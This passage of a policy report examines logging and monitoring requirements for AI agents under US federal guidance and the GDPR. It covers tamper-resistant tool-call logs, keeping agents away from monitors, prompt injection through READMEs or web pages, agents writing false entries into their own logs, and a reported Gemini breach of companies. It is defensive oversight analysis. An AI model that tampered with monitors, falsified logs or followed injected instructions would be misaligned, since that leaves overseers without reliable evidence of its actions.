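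Three months could be too short for an incident involving an agent. According to TechRadar, Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. An agency breached in the same way would have had to retrieve the relevant logs from an archive before searching them.

The Advanced level also requires agencies to encrypt their logs and hash them regularly. Vought does not say who should hold the hashes, although the hashes prove little if the people who can edit the logs can also replace the hashes. After a suspected break-in, the agency must give its logs to the FBI and to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, if they ask. This gives outsiders a copy, but only after the agency has had time to change the original.

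CISA's *Logging Reference Architecture* explains how agencies should meet these requirements. CISA released it on 20 August, according to the GIST of Govt IT podcast *The LRA is Here and the Clock is Ticking!* (2026). Counting from that date, agencies must submit a logging plan by 18 November 2026 and reach the Advanced level by 6 July 2027.

Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* explains that the architecture adds a third category, *immutable* data, for records that may be needed as evidence. A monitor of an agent would need records of recent calls to be both searchable and immutable, because nobody knows in advance which calls will become evidence. Meeting one requirement does not ensure the other, since searchable records may still be editable and immutable ones may be slow to retrieve.

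CISA calls logging "a security-critical capability whose compromise can blind detection, corrupt evidence" and undermine later decisions. It also warns against keeping the only lasting copy in an analytics platform, because the platform may alter events as it takes them in. Conclusions that an AI system draws from the logs count as derived data, and agencies should preserve the link between those conclusions and the original records. If a language model summarises an agent's tool calls, the agency therefore still has to keep the original records of those calls.

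CISA also advises agencies to collect events as close to the authoritative source as practical, according to a vendor's summary, Swish Data's *CISA’s Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*. That source would be the issue tracker for ticket T-481 and the model interface for the model's request.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten practices for incidents that occur while a company trains or tests AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov, their title uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order requires agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

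This is the only one of the four texts that deals specifically with records of tool calls. According to a summary in the National Law Review, an organisation should:

- monitor the model, harness, host and network;
- prevent agents from accessing or interfering with monitors and logs;
- keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which investigators can reconstruct tool calls and reasoning;
- preserve rejected tool calls as far as an investigation needs them;
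- allow network access only to listed destinations, through a monitored gateway;
- treat the model's output as a possible attack on the monitor.

Rejected calls affect where the monitor has to copy data. If the harness refuses to run a command, no process starts and no packets go to the command's target. A recorder on the host or network would have no direct record of the attempt unless it could also read the messages between the harness and the model.

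The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices also call for shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. Before restarting an agent, organisations should check that the monitors, logging and shutdown mechanisms work. The National Law Review adds that they should confirm the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. An out-of-path recorder can fit this scheme if losing its feed triggers a shutdown.

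The agencies recommend that external auditors assess the monitoring, but the operator still keeps the logs. An auditor could approve the arrangements in March without being able to tell whether someone deleted a record in June.

The agencies also define a "control incident" as a significant *uninstructed* action that compromises the operator's rules or safeguards. They count an action as instructed if a hostile text caused it, so the definition would exclude an action an agent took because of a malicious instruction in a README. An investigator needs to know what the agent had read to tell the two cases apart, which is another reason to record results as well as requests.

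The practices have no legal force of their own. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That would give them some weight in lawsuits and contracts, but no court appears to have used them this way yet.

#### Missing identity records and receiving parties

The four monitored layers match four of the five capture points, leaving out the receiving service. TechRadar's opinion piece objects to this gap and adds that the practices also leave out identity records, such as logs of which login an agent used and which permissions it received. The piece calls these records independent evidence because the agent doesn't write them. By its count, about half of roughly 30 incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party that wasn't training or testing the agent involved.

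The author helps run Mitiga, a security vendor, and so has a commercial interest in companies doing more monitoring. The objection about records still seems right, because Hugging Face and Services Australia had no access to OpenAI's harness, and their own systems held evidence that OpenAI's did not.

The practices address identity and outsiders to some extent. They tell organisations to revoke credentials that an agent has accessed and to share timelines and transcripts with affected parties. They also refer to a NIST report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov, but protecting tokens is different from recording their use.

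Identity records also have limits. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May and found that traditional network, device and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If the coding agent is allowed to create tickets, the identity log will show a valid login whether the ticket's text came from the model or from a hostile web page.

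### The NCCoE's open question

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. It is a draft concept paper that invites comments, so it does not require such logs or recommend a way to build them.

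The wording also assumes that agents write their own logs. A tamper-proof log would then preserve whatever the agent reported, including any false entries. The October practices are more useful here because they keep the agent away from the logs.

Progress has been slow. The NCCoE closed the first round of comments in April and has published a summary of them, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not directly help an organisation in Services Australia's position.

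Another part of NIST may provide more specific guidance on records. It is considering additions to SP 800-92, NIST's general guide to log management. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the additions could cover the origin of data and forensic evidence from AI systems.

### A complete record and data protection

A complete record of tool calls will contain data that the operator never meant to keep. If `settings.toml` contains a database password, the result of the coding agent's first call contains it too. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's staff, warns that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in logs. A ticket might also quote a customer's complaint, including their name and address.

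The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. People can ask a company to delete their data. The company may refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, but the October practices don't create that duty because they are voluntary US guidance. To keep the data for an investigation, the company would need another ground for refusing, such as a legal claim.

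M-26-14 raises the same problem for US agencies and leaves the details to CISA, whose guidance must ensure that logs don't capture or expose data unlawfully. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile their duties to preserve data and to delete it before an incident. If they waited, they would have to decide what to delete while investigators were asking for everything.

There are three common ways to reduce the conflict, and each affects the record's value as evidence differently.

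*Redaction at source* removes sensitive text before the record leaves the recorder, so neither a thief who breaks into the store nor an investigator can recover it. Whoever sets the redaction rules decides what counts as sensitive. If an operator's rule removes a whole file path, a reader can't tell whether the path contained a customer's number or evidence of misconduct.

Redaction can also prevent two parties from matching their records. OpenAI and Hugging Face could not have matched the stolen credentials in July if both had recorded only "[password removed]". Keyed hashes would have allowed the match only if both companies had used the same key.

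*Field encryption* leaves the tool's name and the time readable but encrypts the arguments or the result. An investigator with the key can recover the full text. Destroying the key makes the text unreadable without changing the stored record, so a hash chain over the encrypted record remains valid. But an operator with the only copy of the key could deliberately lose it. The monitor also can't use the encrypted fields to detect a harmful call as it happens.

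*Limited access* keeps the full text but restricts who can read it. M-26-14's highest level, for example, gives staff access only when they need it and requires two approvals to retire a log. This approach preserves the most evidence, but a theft would also expose the most data. The GDPR's limits still apply, because they cover storing personal data even if nobody reads it.

| Method | What an investigator can recover | Main risk to the evidence | What a thief obtains from the store |
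|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction at source | Only what the rules left in | The operator can remove too much, and nobody can restore it | The redacted text |
| Field encryption | Everything, with the key | The key holder can refuse to open a record or destroy the key | The unencrypted fields |
| Limited access | Everything | An administrator can misuse access, unless the store prevents changes | Everything |

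A monitor can protect different fields in different ways. It can replace passwords with a keyed hash, because an investigator usually needs to identify which password the agent used without seeing it. Customer data and tool results may contain the instruction that caused a harmful call, so it is better to encrypt them than redact them, with a second copy of the key held outside the operator's control. The tool's name, the login and the time can stay readable, with limits on who can access them.

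The operator can also limit the harm a thief could do with logged credentials. NIST recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. If a token expires after ten minutes, a thief can't use a copy from last week's log, so removing it from the log matters less.
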